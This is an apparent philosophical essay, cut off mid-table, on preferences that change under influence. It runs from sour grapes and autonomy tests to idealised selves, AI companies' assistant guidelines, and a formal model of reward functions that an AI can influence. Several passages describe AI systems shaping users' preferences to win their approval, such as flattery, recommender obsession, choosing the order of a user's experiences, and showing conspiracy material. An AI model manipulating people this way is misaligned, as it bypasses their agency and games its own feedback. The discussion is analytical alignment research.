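In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) argues that the fault lies in the resulting preferences, which are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. Suppose a man fails to get a well-paid job and says he never wanted it, yet still ranks every other job by its pay. If he had planned the change, he would have revised his reasons as well, and would now care less about pay in any job. An observer can test for coherence without knowing how the man changed his mind. But a sufficiently thorough adaptation would change his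 reasons too, and so would pass the test.

### Contentment under deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against measuring welfare by happiness or satisfied desire. People who are poor for a long time may learn to want little and to take pleasure in small comforts. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, they can then report more well-being than their circumstances warrant. Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the start of the Bengal famine, in which widowers often complained of their health and widows hardly ever did. Widows were an especially deprived group, but allocating medical care by these answers would have favored the men.

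In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the argument by considering women who had grown up expecting low pay or violence at home. She and Sen both favour judging policies by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy or taking paid work. By that standard, the fox is worse off without access to the grapes, whatever he thinks of them.

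The difficulty also arises for people who aren't deprived. The philosopher Dale Dorsey describes a status-quo bias by which people come to prefer what they are likely to get. Suppose a town's residents slightly prefer a new theatre to a new car park. The council announces that it will build the car park, people get used to the idea, and by opening day most of them prefer it. If welfare depends on their preferences, the announcement has made the car park the better choice, even though neither plan has changed.

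Dorsey's proposal keeps the authority of preferences but redefines them so that they no longer follow a person's expectations. Any such definition has to identify an attitude that stays the same when only the odds of getting something change. A person's judgements about what is good for her may be more stable than her desires. A resident might lose all desire for a theatre and still think she would be better off with one. But judgements can adapt too, and some of the widows near Calcutta may sincerely have believed that their health was fine.

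### Defending people who have adapted

Much adaptation is sensible. A woman who gives up hope of becoming a concert violinist may come to love teaching music, and it would do her no good to keep longing for the stage. In 2009, Donald Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. He counts a preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never does reflect. He concedes that some kinds of reflection are too weak a test, since people can endorse plainly irrational preferences, and that requiring full information would be too strict.

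Dorsey later argued that if typical adaptive preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some of them are faulty because the person gives the same reason as before but has changed what it means. Suppose a woman wanted a job abroad because it would give her independence. She doesn't get it, and now prefers living with her parents because that gives her "independence", by which she now means freedom from rent. The music teacher need not have made this error.

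Other critics worry about who makes the diagnosis. Serene Khader's 2011 book, the subject of Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, concerns poor and oppressed women whom development organisations hope to help. She describes three mistakes that outsiders make:

- They take a woman's choice among bad options for what she would want if she had better ones.
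- They overlook trade-offs that others impose on her. A woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband may be protecting her income and her physical safety.
- They mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

Khader still thinks that some preferences call for intervention. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and is one we believe people might change if they examined it and lived in better conditions. She doesn't require the preference to be irrational or unconscious. She wants institutions to work out with the women themselves what would improve their lives, starting from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing.

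The reviewer objects that if a woman is choosing reasonably among bad options, the fault lies in the options, and it is unclear why we should call her preference adaptive. The reviewer also thinks Khader moves too quickly from a moral claim, that nobody should urge women to abandon their cultures, to the conclusion that their preferences are autonomous. Better conditions may also change what a woman wants, and if she then prefers her new life, that preference is endogenous too. Khader can say that the change was for the better only because her idea of flourishing doesn't depend entirely on what people prefer.

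When disabled people say they are satisfied with their lives, others often explain this away as adaptation. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes objects that this explanation applies too widely. Women and gay people have also formed preferences under restricted options, but few philosophers would dismiss a gay man's contentment with being gay on that ground. A critic who treats disability differently seems to have already assumed that it is bad for people, when disabled people's testimony was supposed to help answer whether it is.

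The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) reports that disabled people rate their own well-being somewhat lower than the population average but much higher than many non-disabled people assume. It attributes much of the harm they do suffer to discrimination and poverty. These averages cover very different conditions, and Barnes challenges the usual view of disability only for physical disabilities. We can also trust a blind woman when she says she values her life as it is without trusting her to know how it would have gone if she could see.

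Sen and Barnes may disagree less than they seem to. Jessica Begon points out that a preference can be a poor guide to what society owes a person without being irrational. A wheelchair user may reasonably be content to spend her evenings at home, and the city may still owe her a ramp at the concert hall. An official can provide the ramp without claiming to know her interests better than she does.

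### Four tests of a legitimate change

If some adaptations are sound, we need a way to tell which changes discredit a preference. One possible test is whether anyone deceived or coerced the person. Another is whether she would object if she learned how the change happened. John Christman proposed a careful version of this second test in 1991, which he called a historical condition. On his account, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. He also requires that nothing impaired her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

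We could also ask whether she helped direct the process, or whether it left her able to revise the new preference. Each of these tests accepts some changes that look suspect and rejects some that look harmless.

| Test | Passes, but looks suspect | Fails, but looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody deceived or coerced her | A cinema flashes single-frame adverts during a film, and she wants ice cream | A friend lies to get her to a concert, and she falls in love with the music |
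| She would not object on learning how it happened | Her parents raised her to obey her husband, and she is grateful to them | She is embarrassed to learn that she took up opera by copying rich neighbours |
| She can still revise the result | The craving for ice cream, which she can shake off by morning | She has a child and can't stop loving it |
| She took part in directing the change | Always hungry, she trains herself to like the cheapest food | Her parents read to her, and she grows up loving stories |

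The philosopher Roger Crisp used the ice-cream adverts to show how advertising can bypass a person's judgement without telling her anything false. We could stretch "deception" to cover the adverts, but the test would then be closer to Colburn's ban on covert influence. The revision test is easier to defend against its counterexample. A mother can't undo her love for her child, but she may have been free to stop at every stage before she became a parent, and we could require only that freedom. The love of stories is harder to accommodate, because a small child can't direct her own upbringing.

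The hungry woman, whom I take from Colburn's discussion of character planning, raises a different problem.

A woman might have good reason to change her tastes and learn to enjoy cheap food without anyone manipulating her. Her enjoyment is still no evidence that she has enough to eat. So even a legitimate change in preferences can produce approval that is weak evidence about the outcome.

The same is true of Mara. Suppose she knows how farm life will change her, chooses it freely and learns to love it over three years, with the option of going back. Her new tastes pass all four tests, but the tastes she would have kept in the city might pass them too. The tests can rule out preferences produced by hypnosis, but they can't be used to decide between two sets of preferences that were both formed in acceptable ways.

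### When a manipulated person approves

Any test that relies on the person's approval faces a regress, because the approval may itself need to be tested. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who discussed Margo) defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences. In 1986, Marilyn Friedman replied with the case of a woman brought up to obey her husband. The woman strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. If her higher-order preference has authority, she becomes more autonomous by suppressing her resentment. Friedman thinks the resentment may be the better expression of her autonomy.

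If the woman's upbringing could produce her wish to be obedient, it could also produce her approval of that wish, and her approval of that approval. So asking whether she approves, at any level, tests only how thorough her upbringing was.

Christman's added conditions stop the regress because they depend on whether anything impaired her reflection, rather than on her approval. We then need an account of impairment that doesn't depend on what she approves of. Colburn's idea of covert influence provides part of that account, but it may not cover this woman, who could know exactly how her parents raised her and thank them for it. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, and leaves open whether it is sufficient. For an adult who joins a cult, consulting her views from before the manipulation would help, though it risks lock-in. It wouldn't help here,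 because this woman's upbringing began before she had any considered views.

The regress shows that a person's approval of a process can't validate it when the process may have produced that approval. Disapproval is more informative. If the woman is furious when she learns how her parents trained her, she is furious despite training designed to make her grateful. A test like Christman's is therefore more useful for rejecting a change than for approving one.

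### Teachers and manipulators

Education makes the problem harder, because teachers also shape the people who will judge their work. A student who couldn't follow a fugue at fifteen may love Bach at twenty, and she will assess her lessons with an ear her teacher trained. Gerald Dworkin thought a theory of autonomy must separate influences that improve people's critical faculties from those, such as hypnotic suggestion, that subvert them, but he admitted he had no general account of the difference.

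One difference between a teacher and an advertiser is that the teacher can usually explain her method without spoiling it. She can tell a student to listen for the second voice in a piece of music because he will enjoy the piece more once he hears it. Crisp imagines an advertiser who links a brand of cosmetics to customers' unconscious desire for adventure. If the advertiser said openly that adventurous people should buy this brand, the link would look ridiculous and stop working. But openness isn't enough to make an influence educational, since a school could announce that its pupils will chant a creed every morning until they believe it.

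It also matters whether training leaves the student able to find fault with music, including her teacher's favourites. Suppose half the pieces she hears are good, and she likes 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Learning that she likes a piece then raises the probability that it is good from 50 to 80 per cent. If another teacher has drilled a student to like 95 per cent of whatever he plays, good or bad, learning that this student likes a piece leaves the probability at 50 per cent. Although both teachers shaped their students' preferences, only the first student's approval is evidence of the music's quality.

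The calculation assumes that some pieces are good regardless of what either student has learned to like. A similar assumption is easy to accept for arithmetic, where we can check the answers, but harder to accept for a religious upbringing or Mara's love of orchards. A very young child also has little ability to think critically, so there is little for anyone to improve or subvert. We can judge the child's first lessons partly by whether she later becomes able to reject what they taught her.

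### Legitimate value change and AI

Nora Ammann applies these questions to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In her 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues from three premises: human values are malleable, only some changes to them are legitimate, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. She concludes that alignment must ensure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

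In the essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens to jazz for several weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Since both end up with the same taste, the objection to Elsa's change must concern how it happened. Ammann judges such changes by how far the person determined the process and remained able to slow, stop or redirect it.

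A third person, Finley, has no view about jazz until a recommender system, software that selects what a user sees, starts showing Finley videos about it. Within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann considers this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the system may have exploited compulsive habits for a company's profit, but it exerted much less control than Elsa's cult did. Ammann offers her criterion as a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education. The criterion combines the last two tests in the table, so the child who learns to love stories is a difficult case for it as well.

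Forbidding a system to change anyone's values would not solve the problem. A music service that followed this rule strictly would keep playing Daniel music that suited the tastes he had when he fell asleep at the concert. Applied across a society, the rule could produce lock-in by depriving people of the arguments and experiences that lead them to revise their views. Allowing every change that leaves people satisfied is no better, because it would permit the change that left Elsa satisfied.

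In discussion of the essays, Ammann accepted that her criterion would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow made the change legitimate for everyone involved. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes will find that hard to accept. But Ammann fears much worse results if we give up on legitimacy, and allowing the button for peace would require someone to decide which other values should be instilled the same way.

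Applying any such criterion also requires information that people's choices don't contain. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session included 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, responses to a repeated pair changed between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some participants seemed to rely on fewer considerations as the study went on, while others seemed to vary at random.

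If a participant decides on reflection that a patient's drinking history shouldn't matter, a system should respect that change of mind. But if she gives the same new answer because she is tired, her values may not have changed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that methods based on choices alone are poor at revealing how and why preferences change.

It may be easier to examine what Mara's software adviser did than to interpret her later ratings. The adviser could explain why it recommends the farm, suggest a three-month trial while she keeps her flat, and stop raising the subject if she asks. A developer could check the software's records for each of these steps, even if Mara would have given a high rating with or without them.

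## What the person would endorse on reflection

Tests of legitimacy can leave Mara with two acceptable sets of preferences and no way to choose between them, since neither of her possible later selves has properly known the other's life. Some philosophers would consult a hypothetical third Mara, who knows everything relevant and makes no mistakes. Peter Railton gave the best-known version in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. On his account, what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning.

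Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk, partly because it would remind him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he doesn't want them.

The idealised self advises the actual person, who isn't supposed to copy her. A fully informed Mara doesn't need a trial month on the farm, because she already knows what it would teach her, but she might still want the actual Mara to take one.

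The proposal is attractive when preferences are endogenous because the idealised Mara knows both how the adviser's talk would make her content on the farm and how she would have felt if she had stayed in the city. She therefore doesn't favour either life merely because it is the only one she has known. But Lonnie's case is easier than hers, because he wants to feel better throughout and lacks only a fact about milk, whereas Mara's two selves disagree about what is worth wanting. To judge between them, the idealised Mara must know what each life is like for someone who loves it.

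### Living every life

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that anyone could know what each of her possible lives would be like. He considered several ways an idealised self might learn this. She could rely on reports, but a report may not convey what a life is like to someone who has never lived anything similar. She could live each life in turn, but some lives depend on not having experienced others. For example, an Amish woman may know no other way of living, and someone who remembers twenty other lives couldn't live hers as she does. Or the idealised self could lose her memory before each life and recover all her memories at the end, but Sobel saw no reason to expect that someone who suddenly received so many memories would assess them well.

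He also worried about how the idealised self would view the person she advises. Having known so much, she might regard a return to ordinary ignorance as most of us would regard severe brain damage, and think her actual self better off dead. Railton could require her to be sympathetic, but then sympathy would provide part of what he had meant information to provide.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objects that what someone can appreciate in a life depends on her traits, and a trait that helps her appreciate one life may keep her from appreciating another. Mara's restlessness is part of why she enjoys the city, and it would make a winter of pruning unbearable. Someone without any such traits would have no point of view from which to compare the lives, and it is hard to imagine someone with all of them at once. Even if the process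 did turn Mara into someone who could appreciate everything, Mara could reasonably ask why the wishes of a person so unlike her should guide her.

These objections are strongest when the idealised self has to survey every life a person might lead. Mara is comparing only two, and people sometimes live in a city and then on a farm and remember both. But a person has to live one life before the other, and the order may change which one they judge better.

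### The same two years in two orders

We can measure Mara's preference as her rating of the farm minus her rating of the city, so a positive number means she prefers the farm. Her preference is now 4 − 7 = −3. To inform her fully, we give her a year of each life and then ask which she prefers. Suppose each year draws her towards the life she is living, as habit often does. A year on the farm moves her preference halfway from its current value to +9, and a year in the city moves it halfway to −9.

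| Order | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, then city | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| City, then farm | −3 | −6 | +1.5 |

Mara has the same two experiences either way and remembers both, yet she ends up preferring the city in the first case and the farm in the second. Whoever sets the order of the experiences therefore determines which life she prefers. An adviser who wanted her to move would put the farm last, and could then truthfully tell her that she had tried both lives and made up her own mind.

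Longer reflection doesn't settle the matter. If she keeps alternating, starting with the farm, her preference goes to +3, −3, +3, −3 and so on, so the answer depends on when we stop. Averaging the results of the two orders gives −0.75, a slight preference for the city. But Mara doesn't hold that preference after either order, and we would need a reason to weight the orders equally. We also can't just discount the latest experience, because the first might have the strongest effect on someone else.

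By contrast, the order in which a perfect reasoner receives evidence about a fact does not affect her conclusion. Suppose Mara thinks the farmhouse is equally likely to be damp or dry. She then notices a musty smell, which triples the odds of damp, and reads an independent survey, which halves them. She ends at odds of 3 to 2 in favour of damp, whichever came first. So if the order of two experiences changes the verdict of someone who reasons perfectly, the experiences must have done more than inform her.

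To remove this extra effect and keep only what Mara learned, a defender of idealised selves would need a view about which changes improve her judgement. A year on the farm may teach her to notice things in an orchard that she used to miss, while also getting her used to early nights. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object on similar grounds to several attempts to repair preferences, including correcting them for bias and excluding choices made under addiction. Each repair, they argue, requires a judgement about human flourishing or authenticity that the preferences themselves don't supply, and so does "full information". They add that these repairs can discard an obviously distorted preference but can't represent the reasons behind a sound one.

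### Extrapolating what humanity wants

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way for a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world to decide what to do. Under his *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would act on these predicted wishes only where they agreed.

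Yudkowsky begins with a case like Lonnie's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his words and frustrated his wish. From there the proposal moves to wishes that people don't yet have and might find strange. Yudkowsky named three ways in which an extrapolation could become unreliable:

- "spread", when it could come out in many different ways;
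- "muddle", when the person's extrapolated wishes conflict with each other;
- "distance", when the person as she is now would struggle to see how the result follows from anything she wants.

He also wanted the system to need less agreement to refrain from an action than to carry it out.

Mara's two orders are an example of spread. A system following the proposal would find one extrapolated Mara who prefers the city and another who prefers the farm, so it would leave her where she is. This applies the unanimity rule to predicted selves, and it has the same bias towards whichever life she already leads.

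The proposal has one advantage over experimenting on people, which is that the system only predicts how experience would change them. Nobody has to undergo the change first, and the system can't earn a good rating by making people easier to please. But it still has to decide what its predicted people experience, and in what order. "Growing up further together" includes arguing and making friends, and people who hear one side of an argument first may end up with different preferences than if they had heard the other side first. With billions of people, there are far more possible orders than Mara's two. Yudkowsky's answer is that the extrapolation should itself proceed as people would wish. The choice of procedure then depends on their wishes, and we can ask again whether these are the wishes they have now or the ones they would have after extrapolation.

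### Asking several idealised selves

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be many reasonable ways to idealise a person, that they may lead to different values, and that there may be nothing about the actual person that makes one of them correct. Asking an idealised self to choose the procedure doesn't help, because we would first have to choose which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith thinks the actual person may eventually have to decide what to value, with no further fact about her "true" values that could make the decision correct.

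The philosopher David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why we should idealise a person's desires. We trust a working watch over a broken one because there is a correct time for it to show. Correcting a person's desires makes similar sense if some things are good for her whatever she desires, since better-informed desires would track those things more accurately. If her desires are what make things good for her, it is less clear why the corrected desires should replace the ones she has.

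Carlsmith thinks people can still consult imagined, wiser versions of themselves, as advisers whose advice they may reject. Mara could listen to the idealised self who lived on the farm last and to the one who lived in the city last. The first might tell her that the loneliness passes by the second spring, and the second that friends stop visiting after a year. Both would be useful to know, even though the advisers disagree about where she should live.

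The indeterminacy also has limits. Under any sensible idealisation, Lonnie would choose clear fluids. Idealisation works well when a person is mistaken about how to get what she wants, and in harder cases it may narrow the options by ruling out lives that no informed version of her would choose. It doesn't settle cases of self-endorsing change, the cases that led Mara to look for a better judge.

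If the actual Mara has the final say, influencing her beforehand also matters more. An adviser who persuades her that only the farm-last self has really understood both lives has led her to choose that self as judge, and so has determined the verdict.

### Wants about wants

Someone who must decide for herself may already have meta-preferences, including wishes about how other people may change her. The idea entered modern philosophy largely through Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. He wants the second desire to move him to act, and when he takes the drug anyway, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who has the same craving and is glad of it.

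The two men behave the same way, so an observer who saw only their behaviour might infer that they have the same preference. They differ in which desire they want to act on. The unwilling addict wants to resist his craving, and that is a reason to help him which doesn't depend on judging drug use to be bad for everyone.

Meta-preferences can guide an adviser in the same way. Suppose Mara has held for years that people may argue with her and take her to see new places, but may not flatter her or hide a plan's drawbacks. The adviser can follow these rules without knowing which life is better for her or simulating either one. The rules also allow her preferences to change. If she visits an orchard and falls in love with it, nobody has broken them. When a person has a settled wish of this kind, it may be the best guide available, because it predates the intervention and directly concerns how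 her preferences may be changed.

The philosopher Gary Watson questioned in 1975 why a desire about desires should have any special authority, since it is just another desire. The addict's wish to be free of his craving might come from passing shame. So Mara's rules have authority partly because they are settled and fit the rest of what she cares about. Many people have no such rules, or have rules that are too general to apply. For example, "Don't manipulate me" is of little help to an adviser deciding whether to mention the orchard a third time.

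Meta-preferences are no help in judging an intervention that changes them too, as upbringing did for the obedient wife in Marilyn Friedman's example. A drug that created a craving and also made the user glad of it would turn an unwilling addict into a willing one. Mara's adviser could similarly persuade her, over several months, that her dislike of flattery was only a fear of being liked. She would then approve of the flattery that got her to the farm.

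Holding the adviser to Mara's old rules would block this, but it gives authority to her earlier self and so risks lock-in. If her family had taught her never to listen to outsiders, for example, her settled wish not to be persuaded would protect that upbringing from every argument against it. It is easier to defend a narrower rule that lets Mara revise her rules about advisers but forbids an adviser to set out to revise them for her. Her sister could still tell her that she is too suspicious, but a system that stands to gain from looser rules could not.

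### Norms for an assistant

All these proposals look for a better version of the person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that preferences are an unsuitable target for a general-purpose AI assistant because they change and depend on context. They propose that developers align each system with normative standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. They would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to measure everything that matters on a single scale, as they might be when planning delivery routes.

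Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, which look for rules that people with different values could all accept. People who disagree about whether farm life is better than city life might still agree that a relocation adviser must disclose any commission from estate agents, describe the winters as well as the summers, and drop the subject when asked. An auditor could check the adviser's messages against these rules without consulting any of Mara's selves, and her contentment on the farm would not excuse a breach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect this approach to produce many systems with different standards, rather than one that serves humanity's combined preferences.

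The worry is that people's views about norms are endogenous too. Suppose assistants flatter their users for ten years, and most users come to think that a good assistant takes their side. If they then agree on a norm that permits flattery, their agreement is about as good evidence for the norm as Mara's contentment is for the farm. Including people who have never used an assistant would help, but there may be few of them left. Agreeing on the norms early would also help, but it would hold later users to views people formed before they had any experience of the technology.

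This problem is worse because, as Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, technology changes quickly while democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades. Assistants could therefore alter what people expect of them well before anyone finishes negotiating.

Role norms also can't avoid preferences entirely, since a good assistant is supposed to help people get what they want. Two years after the move, Mara may ask the same software to help her sell her flat in the city, which would make it much harder to return. Their roles as user and assistant don't determine whether the software should treat her new tastes as settled or remind her of the old ones. Someone has to write a norm for that, and any such norm will favour either her earlier or her present self. The proposal's strength is that people would have to make this choice openly and in advance, instead of leaving it to whatever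 ratings the system collects.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

So far, the companies have written the standards for their own assistants. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. The provisions discussed here come from *Claude’s Constitution* as it stood in June 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its equivalent the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which replaced one dated 18 August, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI now organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't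 always behave as the documents describe.

Each company relies on more than one self.

| Standard | Document | Whose judgement decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the model is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection | Constitution | An idealised self |
| The model must not create false beliefs that the person would not consent to if she understood what was happening | Constitution | The self before the deception, given the missing facts |
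| The model must not influence people by means that bypass their rational agency | Constitution | No self; the test concerns the process |
| People should leave a conversation feeling better off | Constitution | The later self |
| The model may raise what the person might regret, but must leave the decision to her | Model Spec | The present self, after advice |
| A later request overrides an earlier one of equal authority | Model Spec | The later self |

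Anthropic allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It rules out bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. In a separate passage, Anthropic bars companies building on Claude from using it to manipulate users psychologically "against their own interests". The general rule has no exception for manipulation that serves a user's own good, although this passage, read alone, would seem to permit it.

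Anthropic's definition of deception requires much less idealisation than Railton's account. To find out whether Mara would consent to a false impression, we need only imagine that she understood what the system was doing, without also imagining that she had lived two lives in two orders.

Anthropic's standard for acceptable reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. In one of its examples, someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. That reliance is fine, but it might not be if she had said she wanted to improve her own skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

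These cases are fairly clear because the person's aims are known and stable. But suppose a man talks to Claude every evening for a year and gradually stops calling his friends. He might have been appalled if he had considered this before the first conversation, yet sincerely endorse it after a year of easy company. The phrase "on reflection" doesn't specify which reflection counts, and as with Mara's two years, the answer may depend on what came first.

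Anthropic doesn't rely only on that phrase. It also tells Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing and to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what it means to be good for someone. By that wisdom, flattery and encouraging isolation are corrosive, and moralising and paternalism are disrespectful. This is an outside standard, closer to Voorhoeve's public list of goods than to anyone's preferences, and it would count against the year of evenings even if the man had come to love them. Claude could be accused of deciding what is good for people if it applies this standard, which is presumably why Anthropic also warns it against paternalism.

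OpenAI addresses the idealised self more directly in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The company rejects both a model that optimises for immediate approval and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If she is about to send an angry email, it can point out that she may regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The predicted self's view may therefore serve as advice, much as Carlsmith suggests, but the actual person makes the final decision.

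OpenAI's earlier wording on manipulation and reliance was more specific. The red-line principles in its October 2025 version ruled out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and thezvi reports that the red lines haven't changed. That version also told models to support people's ties to others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Under the current value of human agency, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

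The Spec also contains a small-scale case like Parfit's Russian. A user states a meta-preference by telling the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should ask whether she wants to make an exception and place the order if she confirms. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask. If she mentions her old instruction while overriding it, thezvi explains, the model should order the cake without asking.

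thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, or at least make an override considerably harder. For sweets, a user could reasonably want that option, since she knows the temptation and has chosen the restriction herself. A rule that let every past instruction bind would produce lock-in. OpenAI's rule avoids that, but it offers little protection if the later request is itself the product of influence. A shopping assistant that had spent the week showing her pictures of cake would need only a yes.

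OpenAI's approach to style also defers to the later self, though less explicitly. Infobae reports that the company removed most of its detailed style guidance because responses should suit each user, and that it treats users' feedback and context as the evidence of what suits them. A user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective on a political question, but the model must not infer that she wants one from what it thinks she would like to hear. Infobae reports no comparable limit for tone, and a user who has had months of warm, admiring replies may come to prefer them because she has had them.

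Edelman and colleagues criticise documents like these for a different reason. They class OpenAI's Model Spec and written constitutions for AI as "values-as-text", meaning that developers write values in ordinary language and rely on a language model to interpret them, without committing to an account of what values are. They want more structured models of value that could distinguish a reconsidered value from one that has drifted under pressure, though they concede that such models are still mostly theoretical. Their criticism applies with some force to "would endorse on reflection". Claude has to predict what the man would endorse from what he has told it over a year of evening conversations, and if he does reflect on the arrangement, he may well do so by talking to Claude.

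## Which preferences an AI system should serve if it can change them

A written standard such as "would endorse on reflection" can leave open which reflection counts, but a reward function has to be specific, because each step of training needs a number based on somebody's preferences at some moment. If those preferences change during the interaction, the developers have to choose which version to use. Otherwise, the way they collect feedback will determine which version is used.

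Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model that makes explicit the choice of which preferences a system should serve, and compared eight ways of making it. They found flaws in all eight. Some reward a system for changing people in ways they may not want, and others are so cautious that the system can often do nothing.

### Adding the person to the model

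Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and one reward function that scores each step. The dynamic-reward version adds Θ, the set of evaluative states the person could be in. An evaluative state θ includes anything that affects how she rates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step, the model gives the probability

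T(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

that the world will move to state *s*ₜ₊₁ and the person to θₜ₊₁, given the present state of each and the system's action *a*ₜ. One action can therefore change the world, the person or both.

Each evaluative state θ has its own reward function. We write *r*(θ, *t*) for the score that θ gives to what happens at step *t*, even if the person is in a different evaluative state at that step. For Mara, the state of the world is whether she lives in the city or on the farm, and θ is whether she has a city dweller's tastes or a farmer's. Her adviser can recommend the farm or keep quiet. Each of the two rows in her table is a reward function, and the city dweller's row scores farm life even though Mara would have a farmer's tastes while living it.

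Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her at that moment. A false belief about train times or a week of broken sleep might therefore show up as a new reward function, though neither changes what she wants for its own sake. They would prefer to keep such influences separate from the reward function, but doubt that learning methods can do so reliably.

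Now suppose the system takes *n* steps. If we score a policy π by a single evaluative state throughout, its expected total is

V(π, θ) = E[*r*(θ, 0) + *r*(θ, 1) + … + *r*(θ, *n* − 1)].

A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every evaluative state the person could reach. Formally, if Θ is the set of those states and V(π, θ) is the value of policy π as judged from state θ, no π satisfies V(π, θ) ≥ V(π′, θ) for every θ in Θ and every alternative policy π′. When some policy is best according to every state, it is a natural choice, and we don't need to decide which preferences count.

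An influence incentive is a property of an objective. Let π₀ be the inaction baseline, in which the system does nothing at any step. An objective creates an influence incentive if, for every policy π\* that is best under it,

P(θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ | π\*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ | π₀).

In words, every best policy changes the course the person's preferences take, or the chances of each course, compared with what would have happened without the system. The definition doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so it covers a tutor who leads a student to love algebra. It also covers a system that prevents a change of mind, and changes that are only side effects. Other researchers use a narrower definition that counts influence only when it is a means to more reward, and path-specific objectives build on that definition.

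### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy material or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. Carroll and colleagues spell out the scores for a mathematically identical case:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy material |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
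| Bob's changed preferences | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the changed Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stops being one. Over three steps, constant exposure scores −300 by the original preferences and inaction scores 30. By the changed preferences, constant exposure scores 300 and inaction scores −300. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

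Suppose the developers let Bob score each step by the preferences he has at that step. He rates the first exposure at −100, because he still has his original preferences, and each later one at 100.

| Number of steps | Exposure at every step | Inaction at every step |
|---|---|---|
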